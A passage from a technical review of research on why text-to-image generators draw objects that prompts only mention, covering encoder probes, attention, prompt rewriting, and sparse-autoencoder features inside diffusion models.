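An image can include the target and still be correct. For instance, an imagined friend may appear in a thought bubble. The researchers distinguish disruptive errors, in which the target spoils the scene (the coach has a tiger's head), from silent errors, in which it appears in a detail (a tiger on the team's banner).

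Claude Opus 5 labelled the pictures by answering a series of yes-or-no questions. It agreed with human labels on whether a picture over-realized its target with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two humans agreed with each other at 0.75. The table gives the percentage of pictures with an error. The first three systems are closed.

| System | Negation | Mental state | Figurative | Hidden viewpoint | All |
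|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram v3 | 8 | 53 | 32 | 83 | 41 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2 | 61 | 51 | 69 | 43 |
| Nano Banana | 12 | 56 | 41 | 95 | 49 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43 | 73 | 39 | 75 | 53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34 | 87 | 40 | 78 | 54 |
| OmniGen2 | 51 | 86 | 45 | 81 | 61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64 | 84 | 61 | 76 | 68 |
| Qwen-Image | 64 | 89 | 62 | 89 | 73 |

These rates are for difficult prompts, because the researchers kept a handwritten prompt only if Google's Gemini had over-realized its target in at least one of three trial pictures. They therefore also tested 397 prompts from real users, chosen by wording alone. Across all eight systems, the error rates on these were 60 per cent for negation, 51 per cent for mental states, 28 per cent for figurative prompts and 80 per cent for hidden viewpoints. When one of the researchers relabelled 202 of the resulting pictures,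 the estimates fell by 2 to 12 percentage points. Prompts of these four kinds made up about 2 per cent of the 10,000 the team sampled.

The targets did not appear by coincidence. When Huang and colleagues replaced the target word with a blank, the target appeared in at most 9 per cent of pictures for any system and family.

Common automatic scores miss errors in generated images. One test used pairs of images made by the same generator from the same prompt, where only one image in each pair had an error. CLIP's similarity score was higher for the image with the error in 64 per cent of the pairs. Many studies of encoder edits rely on this score, but it would be a poor way to check whether an edit had removed an object.

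### Is the difference in the encoder's output?

To test whether the encoders had lost the difference between a mentioned and a requested object, Huang and colleagues wrote a control for each prompt that keeps the target word but asks for the object. The control for the fierce coach, for example, puts a real tiger beside him. They trained a linear probe to distinguish prompts from controls using only the target word's vector at the layer whose output the generator receives. The target words in the test prompts did not appear in the training data. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent; chance is 50.

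| Encoder | Negation | Mental state | Figurative | Hidden viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 95 | 81 | 87 | 53 |
| CLIP-bigG | 96 | 87 | 87 | 60 |
| T5-XXL | 95 | 89 | 94 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100 | 92 | 91 | 60 |

In three families, the vector for "tiger" differs systematically depending on whether the prompt asks for a tiger. The researchers conclude that a loss of information in the encoder does not explain the errors in those families. The conclusion is sound, but the probe could succeed even if the encoder does not represent that the object should stay out of the picture. The controls replace words such as "no" and "imagines", and a trace of those words in the target's vector would be enough to tell the prompts apart.

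If the encoder's marking kept objects out of pictures, a clearer marking should mean fewer errors. The researchers compared each prompt's error rate with its probe margin, the distance from its vector to the probe's dividing line. Within each of the three families, the rank correlations lay between −0.28 and 0.28, and their sign varied between encoders. The feature thus identified the kind of prompt almost perfectly but did not predict which prompts would fail. The margin is an imperfect measure because the probe learned to separate two sets of prompts, not to grade how firmly a prompt excludes something.

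For hidden viewpoints, the probes performed close to chance in every layer of every encoder. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder loses the information. But they probed only the target's vector, and the generator receives all the others too. In the drawer prompt, the word "closed" has its own vector, which the generator could in principle combine with the one for "frog". In CLIP, the probes also fail because the target's vector cannot depend on later words, when those are the words that indicate the target is hidden. The result shows that the encoders do not mark hidden objects as hidden, but the prompt may still be recoverable from their output.

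### Asking Qwen-Image's encoder

Qwen-Image's encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, can also answer questions. The researchers gave it each prompt and asked whether the target would be visible in a faithful picture. The right answer for the original prompts was no, and the encoder answered correctly for 100 per cent of the negation prompts, 75 per cent of the mental-state prompts, 84 per cent of the figurative prompts and 56 per cent of the hidden-viewpoint prompts. Yet the generator, which uses the same encoder, wrongly drew the target in 64, 89, 62 and 89 per cent of pictures, respectively.

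Even if every encoder error coincided with a wrong picture, many pictures would still be wrong where the encoder answers correctly. For mental states, the encoder answers correctly in 75 per cent of cases and 89 per cent of pictures are wrong, so both must happen in at least 64 per cent of cases (0.75 + 0.89 − 1), if the labelled pictures are typical.

The answers are weaker evidence about the vectors than the probes are. To answer a question, Qwen2.5-VL processes it along with the prompt, then does further computation to produce a word. The generator receives vectors from a run without the question. Qwen2.5-VL can identify the tiger as a figure of speech when asked, but the vectors passed to the generator may not contain that information.

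Fixing errors by fine-tuning the encoder does not prove that the original encoder had lost information. Park and colleagues reduced negation errors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by fine-tuning its encoder, CLIP-L, but a linear probe can already distinguish negated from requested objects in the original CLIP-L 95 per cent of the time. For instance, fine-tuning may have weakened the hat information in the vectors for "not wearing a hat", and an unchanged generator would then draw fewer hats.

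### Attention to the target

Huang and colleagues measured how much attention image positions give to different words in the prompt in FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. When the prompt only mentioned the target object, a token of the target received on average 83 to 90 per cent as much attention as when the control prompt asked for the object. Words that should keep the object out, such as "no" and "imagines", received 60 to 76 per cent as much attention as ordinary words. For hidden viewpoints, attention to the target was practically the same under both prompts.

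The error rate also rose with attention to the target. In FLUX.1-dev, it was 44 per cent among the pictures with the least attention to the target and 77 per cent among those with the most. The error rate fell from 60 to 25 per cent as attention to the excluding words increased. The other two generators showed the same trends, though the effect of the excluding words was weaker.

These results fit a generator that draws the objects a prompt mentions, whether or not the prompt asks for them. But as with the heat maps for words, the error may cause the attention rather than result from it. A better test would be to block or add attention and then count the unwanted objects.

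The researchers added a sentence to 193 mental-state and figurative prompts, stating that the target should not appear in the image. With GPT-Image-1.5, the share of images showing the target fell from 89 to 14 per cent for mental-state prompts and from 57 to 8 per cent for figurative prompts. With the five open systems, the share hardly changed for mental-state prompts (86 to 85 per cent) and rose from 54 to 66 per cent for figurative prompts. For these systems, mentioning the target again seems to make it more likely to appear.

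A plausible reason is that training captions seldom mention objects that are not in the picture. A generator that always draws what the caption mentions will therefore almost always be right during training, so training does little to teach it the difference that the probes detect. None of these studies tested this explanation by retraining a generator on captions that mention absent objects.

### Prompt rewriting

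Before they generate anything, many commercial systems have a language model rewrite the user's prompt. Let $P$ be the user's prompt and $P'$ the rewritten one. The encoder receives only $P'$, so with a single text path the bound becomes

$$I(B;X) \le I(B;C) \le I(B;P')$$

where $B$ is still a property of $P$. If the rewriter removes a detail, the encoder never receives it. If the rewriter adds one, the encoder will represent it faithfully although the user did not ask for it. Anyone who runs $P$ through the encoder to explain the picture is studying vectors that the generator did not use.

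Huang and colleagues measured the effect of prompt rewriting by giving the five open systems two sets of rewritten prompts, one from the rewriter supplied with Qwen-Image and the other from Ideogram's Magic Prompt. The rewritten prompts were about six times as long as the originals. Excluding hidden viewpoints, Ideogram's rewrites eliminated 58 per cent of the errors and Qwen's eliminated 21 per cent. On negation prompts, Qwen's rewriter raised Qwen-Image's error rate from 64 to 81 per cent.

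The difference comes from how the two rewriters treat the target. Ideogram's rewriter dropped it from 95 per cent of negation prompts, while Qwen's explicitly excluded it in 98 per cent. Across all prompt families, the error rate was 2 per cent when the rewritten prompt no longer mentioned the target, 38 per cent when it explicitly excluded the target, 60 per cent when it mentioned it and 84 per cent when it asked for it to be shown. Rewriting helps mostly by removing the word before the prompt reaches the generator. With hidden viewpoints, both rewriters kept the target in at least 90 per cent of prompts and described it as visible in about half. In those cases the rewriter misread the original prompt, and the generator correctly drew what the rewritten one described.

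Rewriting also changes results on ordinary prompts. *Boogu-Image-0.1* puts its generator inside an agent that rewrites the prompt, and its overall score on a benchmark of English prompts rose from 51.0 to 53.7. According to the paper, closed systems such as Nano-Banana-Pro and GPT-Image-2 also owe their results to several components working together, and their makers disclose little about them.

The low error rates of closed systems on negation have no clear explanation. GPT-Image-1.5 may have a generator that can leave out what the prompt excludes, or a rewriter that deletes the mention of it before the encoder receives the prompt. Researchers can check what text the encoder received in Ideogram, which returns its rewritten prompts, but GPT-Image and Nano Banana don't return theirs.

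## What do features inside the generator explain that encoder features do not?

The encoder turns a given prompt into the same vectors every time, but the picture changes with the seed, which sets the noise the generator starts from. Encoder features therefore cannot explain why a dog stands on the left in one picture and on the right in another made from the same prompt. Such differences come from the noise and from what the generator does with it, so explaining them requires looking inside the generator.

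### One embedding, many pictures

In a U-Net's cross-attention, the keys and values are the same for every seed, but the queries come from the unfinished image, which starts as pure noise. One patch of noise may match "dog" slightly better than its neighbours and so receive more of that token's value. If this makes the patch more dog-like, it will match even better at the next step. In this way, small differences in the initial noise can lead to different layouts.

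The variance formula from the beginning of this reference sets a limit on what the encoder can explain. The table applies the formula to invented numbers for a dog's distance from the left edge, as a percentage of the picture's width.

| Prompt | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog in a field" | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 500 |
| "a dog at the left edge of a field" | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 50 |

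The eight positions have an average of 35 and a variance of 500. The two prompt averages each lie 15 from the overall average, so the variance between prompts is $15^2 = 225$. The average variance within a prompt is $(500+50)/2 = 275$:

$$500 = 225 + 275$$

The best prediction of the dog's position from the embedding is the average position for that prompt, so encoder features can explain at most 45 per cent of the variance in this example. They can also explain why the position varies more with one prompt than with the other, but not which seed puts the dog at 20 and which at 80.

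The 275 splits further into two parts. Averaged over the two prompts, the dog's positions for the four seeds are 15, 30, 40 and 55, which have a variance of 212.5. This part comes from noise that moves the dog the same way under either prompt. The remaining 62.5 depends on the combination of prompt and seed, since going from seed 1 to seed 4 moves the dog by 60 points under one prompt and by 20 under the other. The generator's activations depend on the prompt and the noise together, so they could in principle account for all three parts of the variance.

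Generator features are easy to misread because one that predicts a dog in the image may only reflect the word "dog" in the prompt. To find out whether the feature carries information beyond the prompt, researchers have to compare images generated from the same prompt, as Zaleska and colleagues did in their tests on gender, age and race.

### Layout in the first denoising step

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied the order in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 forms an image. They trained a separate SAE on each of three blocks in and around the middle of the U-Net, at the start, middle and end of a 50-step process. To label the features, they ran detection and segmentation software on the finished images. They named a feature after an object if the areas where it was active overlapped enough with the object's outline.

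They then used the labels to predict where things would appear. At each image position, they took the most active features, averaged the word vectors of their labels, and compared the average with the word vector of an object in the prompt. For "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background", activations from the first step were enough to outline the men, the dirt and the trees. At that step, the generator's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable.

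The text embedding has no image positions, so it cannot contain the layout of a particular picture. It can still make some layouts more likely than others, since trees "in the background" usually end up near the top. The fair baseline for predicting a picture's layout is therefore the average layout of other pictures generated from the same prompt.

Interventions gave causal evidence for the order. For "An apple in a basket", the researchers strengthened the apple features in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere, and the apples appeared in that quarter. Such edits worked only in the early steps. By the middle steps the layout was settled, but adding a style feature at every position still changed the style. By the end, only small texture details could change. Steering the text encoder can't target one part of the picture in this way, because a direction added to a token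 has no coordinates and can affect every position that attends to the token.

### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, can generate a picture in a single step, so any order in how it builds the picture has to appear across its layers. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, were the first to train SAEs inside a text-to-image generator. Eleven blocks of SDXL Turbo's U-Net receive the prompt through cross-attention. They ablated each block in turn and kept the four with the largest effect on the picture. For each of the four, they trained an SAE with 5,120 features on what the block adds at each image position, using pictures from 1.5 million prompts.

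| Block | Apparent role | Similarity of activating pictures | Change where active | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | layout and main subjects | 0.76 | 148.2 | 116.0 |
| mid.0 | unclear | 0.70 | 69.2 | 32.2 |
| up.0.0 | local details | 0.74 | 105.3 | 38.4 |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture, lighting | 0.73 | 125.0 | 26.8 |

The similarity column compares pictures that strongly activate the same feature, using CLIP. Random pictures scored 0.57 and pictures of the same prompt 0.89. The last two columns give the average change per pixel, out of a possible 765, when the researchers pushed a feature far down. (The paper's table labels these two columns the other way round, but its text says that the up.0.0 and up.0.1 features act more strongly where they are active, so the labels are probably a slip.)

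Editing features in up.0.1 changed the image 4.7 times as much where the features were active as where they were not, compared with 1.3 times for down.2.1. A texture feature therefore mostly affects the region where it is active, while a layout feature alters the whole scene. But the intervention was extreme, since subtracting ten times a feature's activation leaves it at minus nine times its normal value. A smaller edit might have less effect outside the active region.

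A prompt for a film still of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue activated different kinds of features in different parts of the generator. In down.2.1, the most active features corresponded to the sloth, the suit and the party lights. Those in up.0.0 included the buttons on the suit and the animal's lower jaw, and those in up.0.1 included shadows and the texture of hair. In mid.0, one feature responded to the lower right part of faces and another to the left border of the main object. The word "tuxedo" may imply buttons, but only the generator determines their positions in the image.

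To test how well features control the picture, Surkov and colleagues generated two pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as one of a bunny and one of a pig, and moved features from one to the other. In eight of the nine kinds of edit they tried, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than single neurons or whole activation vectors did, for a given amount of change to the picture. The exception was deleting an object, where the object sometimes moved to another spot instead of disappearing. Edits to colour, material, background and style relied mostly on up.0.1, and the others mostly on up.0.0.

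Edits rarely used down.2.1, which surprised the researchers because its features had strong effects elsewhere. It was probably rarely used because the two pictures shared their noise and most of their prompt, so their layouts already matched and there was little to transfer.

The features also worked without further training in ordinary SDXL, which takes many steps to generate an image. Surkov and colleagues suggest that SDXL Turbo goes from composition to texture across its blocks, much as slower models do across their steps.

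### Local detail that CLIP lacks

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, in *Revelio*, studied the information in generators' activations without generating images. They added a little noise to existing photographs, ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, and trained SAEs and small classifiers on the activations. With photographs of cats and dogs, SAE features from the U-Net's middle layer grouped animals in similar positions, such as dogs in profile. Features from a later layer grouped animals by breed, and features from the layer after that grouped photographs by textures such as grass. A classifier identified the breed correctly in 70.0 per cent of cases using the middle layer and 88.6 per cent using the first of the later layers. In a diffusion transformer, the best of the tested blocks was in the middle and also reached 88.6 per cent.

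The accuracy figures are better evidence than the paper's measure of feature purity. That measure is the standard deviation of the class labels among the ten pictures that activate a feature most, so it depends on how the dataset numbers its classes. The breed features scored 8.59 (lower is purer), but ten random pictures would score about 10 if the 37 breeds are numbered from 1 to 37.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether generator features add anything to CLIP's by giving features from both CLIP and Stable Diffusion to LLaVA, a question-answering model.

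| Image features given to LLaVA | Score |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.6 |
| CLIP and DINOv2 | 47.0 |
| CLIP and Stable Diffusion, little noise | 59.9 |
| CLIP and Stable Diffusion, more noise | 56.8 |

The gain suggests that the generator represents local detail that CLIP's image encoder does not supply. The DINOv2 result shows that adding a second set of features does not always help. But the gain is small and nearly disappears with more noise. Because the experiment used existing photographs, it shows only that the information is present, not that the generator uses it to generate images.

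### When a change enters the picture

Activations at neighbouring denoising steps are very similar. An SAE trained on the whole sequence therefore spends most of its features on content that one step passes to the next. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) removed that content first. They recorded the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in the process. If $a_i$ is the activation at point $i$, they fitted a linear prediction from the previous point and kept the error:

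$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The SAE received $a_0$ and the five errors $r_1,\dots,r_5$ as one long vector, so each feature describes a pattern over time. Of these features, 64 per cent had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between points, compared with 4 per cent in an SAE trained on the raw sequence. However, the SAE trained on errors explained 47 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the one trained on the raw sequence explained 58 per cent.

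To check the timing, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They then inferred when the switch had happened from the time courses of the five features that changed most. They were right in 60 per cent of 1,160 cases, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With features from the SAE trained on the raw sequence, the method did no better than guessing, because it placed nearly every switch at the first transition.

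This is good evidence about when a prompt influences the image, which the encoder's vectors cannot show because they are complete before generation starts. It is weaker evidence about what the features mean. The researchers leave the features' meaning and causal role open, and report that five features are not enough to identify the kind of edit.

### Features in diffusion transformers

Methods used on the U-Net need changes to work on large transformers. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, mainly at layer 18. At first, more than 99 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they almost never activated. A few directions contained most of the variation in the activations, and the SAE used its features to represent those. Rescaling the directions to equal variance reduced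 the share of dead features to below 30 per cent.

The researchers had Google's Gemini describe what activates each feature and then judge from the description which pictures activate it. By this test, SAE features were more interpretable than the network's neurons. Steering a feature often had the effect that its activating pictures suggested, but only if the prompt already called for something similar. A feature for anime style changed pictures generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not those from "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that features in later layers have little effect unless they fit the picture that earlier layers have begun.

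*D-Scope* compares 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and keeps two aspects of each feature apart. One is visual evidence, namely the 64 image patches, each from a different picture, in which the feature is most active. The other is the feature's direction $d_i$, which the researchers add to the generator's activations to steer it. They encode the patches with SigLIP 2 and average them into a vector $v_i$, giving more weight to patches with higher activation. To make a dress red, they choose the feature that maximises

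$$v_i \cdot \frac{t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})}{\lVert t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})\rVert}$$

where $t$ is SigLIP 2's text embedding. Subtracting "dress" keeps the method from choosing a feature for dresses in general. They then regenerate the picture from the same prompt and noise, adding $d_i$ only at the positions of the dress.

The test had 1,000 such edits. The table compares the best SAE for each generator with rewriting the prompt and with adding the difference between the activations for the old and new prompts. "Gain" is the rise in SigLIP 2's score for the edited object, and "change elsewhere" measures visible difference outside it. Both are multiplied by 1,000.

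| Generator | Edit | Gain | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | new prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 |
| SANA-Sprint | activation difference | 38.8 | 147.4 |
| SANA-Sprint | one SAE feature | 33.4 | 165.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | new prompt | 36.4 | 289.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | activation difference | 29.0 | 59.5 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | one SAE feature | 22.6 | 54.3 |

One feature achieved 86 per cent of the gain from adding the activation difference on SANA-Sprint and 78 per cent on Nitro-1-PixArt. Rewriting the prompt changed the rest of the picture more than twice as much as the feature did on SANA-Sprint, and more than five times as much on Nitro-1-PixArt. A new prompt gives the generator a new embedding, which affects every part of the picture, while an edit inside the generator can start from one object. The advantage comes more from choosing where to edit than from the SAE, since adding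 the activation difference at the same positions preserved the surroundings about equally well.

### Naming features with CLIP and SigLIP

The SAEs learn their features from the generator's activations alone, but researchers often name and score those features with CLIP or a similar model. The explanation can then lack any property that the scoring model represents poorly. Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o name the features of down.2.1 and used CLIP to compare the names with pictures. The average similarity was 0.21 for pictures that activate a feature, 0.19 for pictures generated from an empty prompt with only that feature switched on in the block, and 0.12 for random pictures. As far as CLIP can measure, the names describe both what activates the features and what the features add to a picture.

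However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that CLIP is poor at judging spatial relations, and layout is one of the main things the generator adds. A feature that swapped the positions of a dog and a cat would change the picture but hardly affect its CLIP score. Surkov and colleagues print 20 of the feature names for down.2.1, the block they consider responsible for composition. Typical names are "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Indoor plants and greenery", and none refers to a position in the picture. Either the features represent objects, or the naming method missed their effect on layout. SDXL Turbo also receives its prompts through CLIP text encoders, so the same weakness can affect both the picture and its score.

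*D-Scope* uses SigLIP 2 to select the feature, choose the steering strength for each picture and score the result. If SigLIP 2 gives glossy brown tables a high score for "wooden table", the method could select a feature for glossy brown instead of wood, apply it at the strength that scores best, and record a success.

Keeping the visual evidence separate from the intervention partly solves this problem. Anyone can look at the 64 patches and see whether they show wood, and SigLIP 2 doesn't affect what the direction does once it is added. The researchers also use measures that don't rely on matching pictures to text. They use DINOv3, an image-only model, to check whether a feature's patches resemble each other, and they compare the two pictures directly to measure changes outside the object. For one feature that responds to nudity, they use human labels, and its activation separates 118 new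 pictures with an AUC of 0.98. But none of these checks establishes whether the table turned to wood, which would require people to judge the edited objects.

The detection and segmentation labels of Tinaz and colleagues avoid much of the problem, and they work well for layout because they come with outlines. But they name a feature after the objects it occurs with, so a feature for shadows or brushwork may get a misleading name or none.

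### What generator features leave out

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly. With 20 active features per position, the SAEs of Surkov and colleagues explained 78.8 per cent of the variance in down.2.1 and 74.2 per cent in up.0.1. Replacing a block's output with its reconstruction changed the average pixel by 56 out of 765 for down.2.1 and by 30 for up.0.1. The picture changed more for down.2.1 even though its reconstruction was better, probably because a small error in layout moves many pixels. Surkov and colleagues, like Tinaz and colleagues, keep such errors out of their experiments by adding feature directions to the original activations, so the part that the SAE does not explain still affects every steered picture.

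Better reconstruction does not guarantee a better explanation. One SAE in *D-Scope* accounted for 99.97 per cent of the variance in an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt, but only 1.5 per cent of its features were in use. In a sample of its features, 0.5 per cent were active in enough pictures for the researchers to collect patches.

A feature with a clear label can also fail to respond to what the label describes. Surkov and colleagues took the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each feature's name and generated pictures from them. On average, a feature was active anywhere in only 60 per cent of the pictures generated for it. So a picture may contain glasses even if the "eyewear" feature is inactive.

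Many features in mid.0 activate on recognisable kinds of picture, but steering them changes the generated picture only subtly. *D-Scope* selected a feature for each of ten artistic styles by how specifically it responded to that style, then reversed it whenever it was strongly active. In SANA-Sprint, a style classifier no longer recognised the style in 53.8 per cent of pictures, compared with 3.5 per cent when a feature for a different style was reversed. The features clearly contribute to their styles, but almost half of the pictures kept the style. Results also differed between styles and generators. Mosaic was easy to suppress in SANA-Sprint and Neon Lines was not, while the opposite was true in Nitro-1-PixArt.

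A list of features also does not explain how the generator computes one from another. Wang, Fan and Pan could follow a spatial relation from one attention head to the next in their small transformers. But for SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues offer the sequence from composition to detail to texture only as a preliminary hypothesis, and did not trace which layout features lead to which details.
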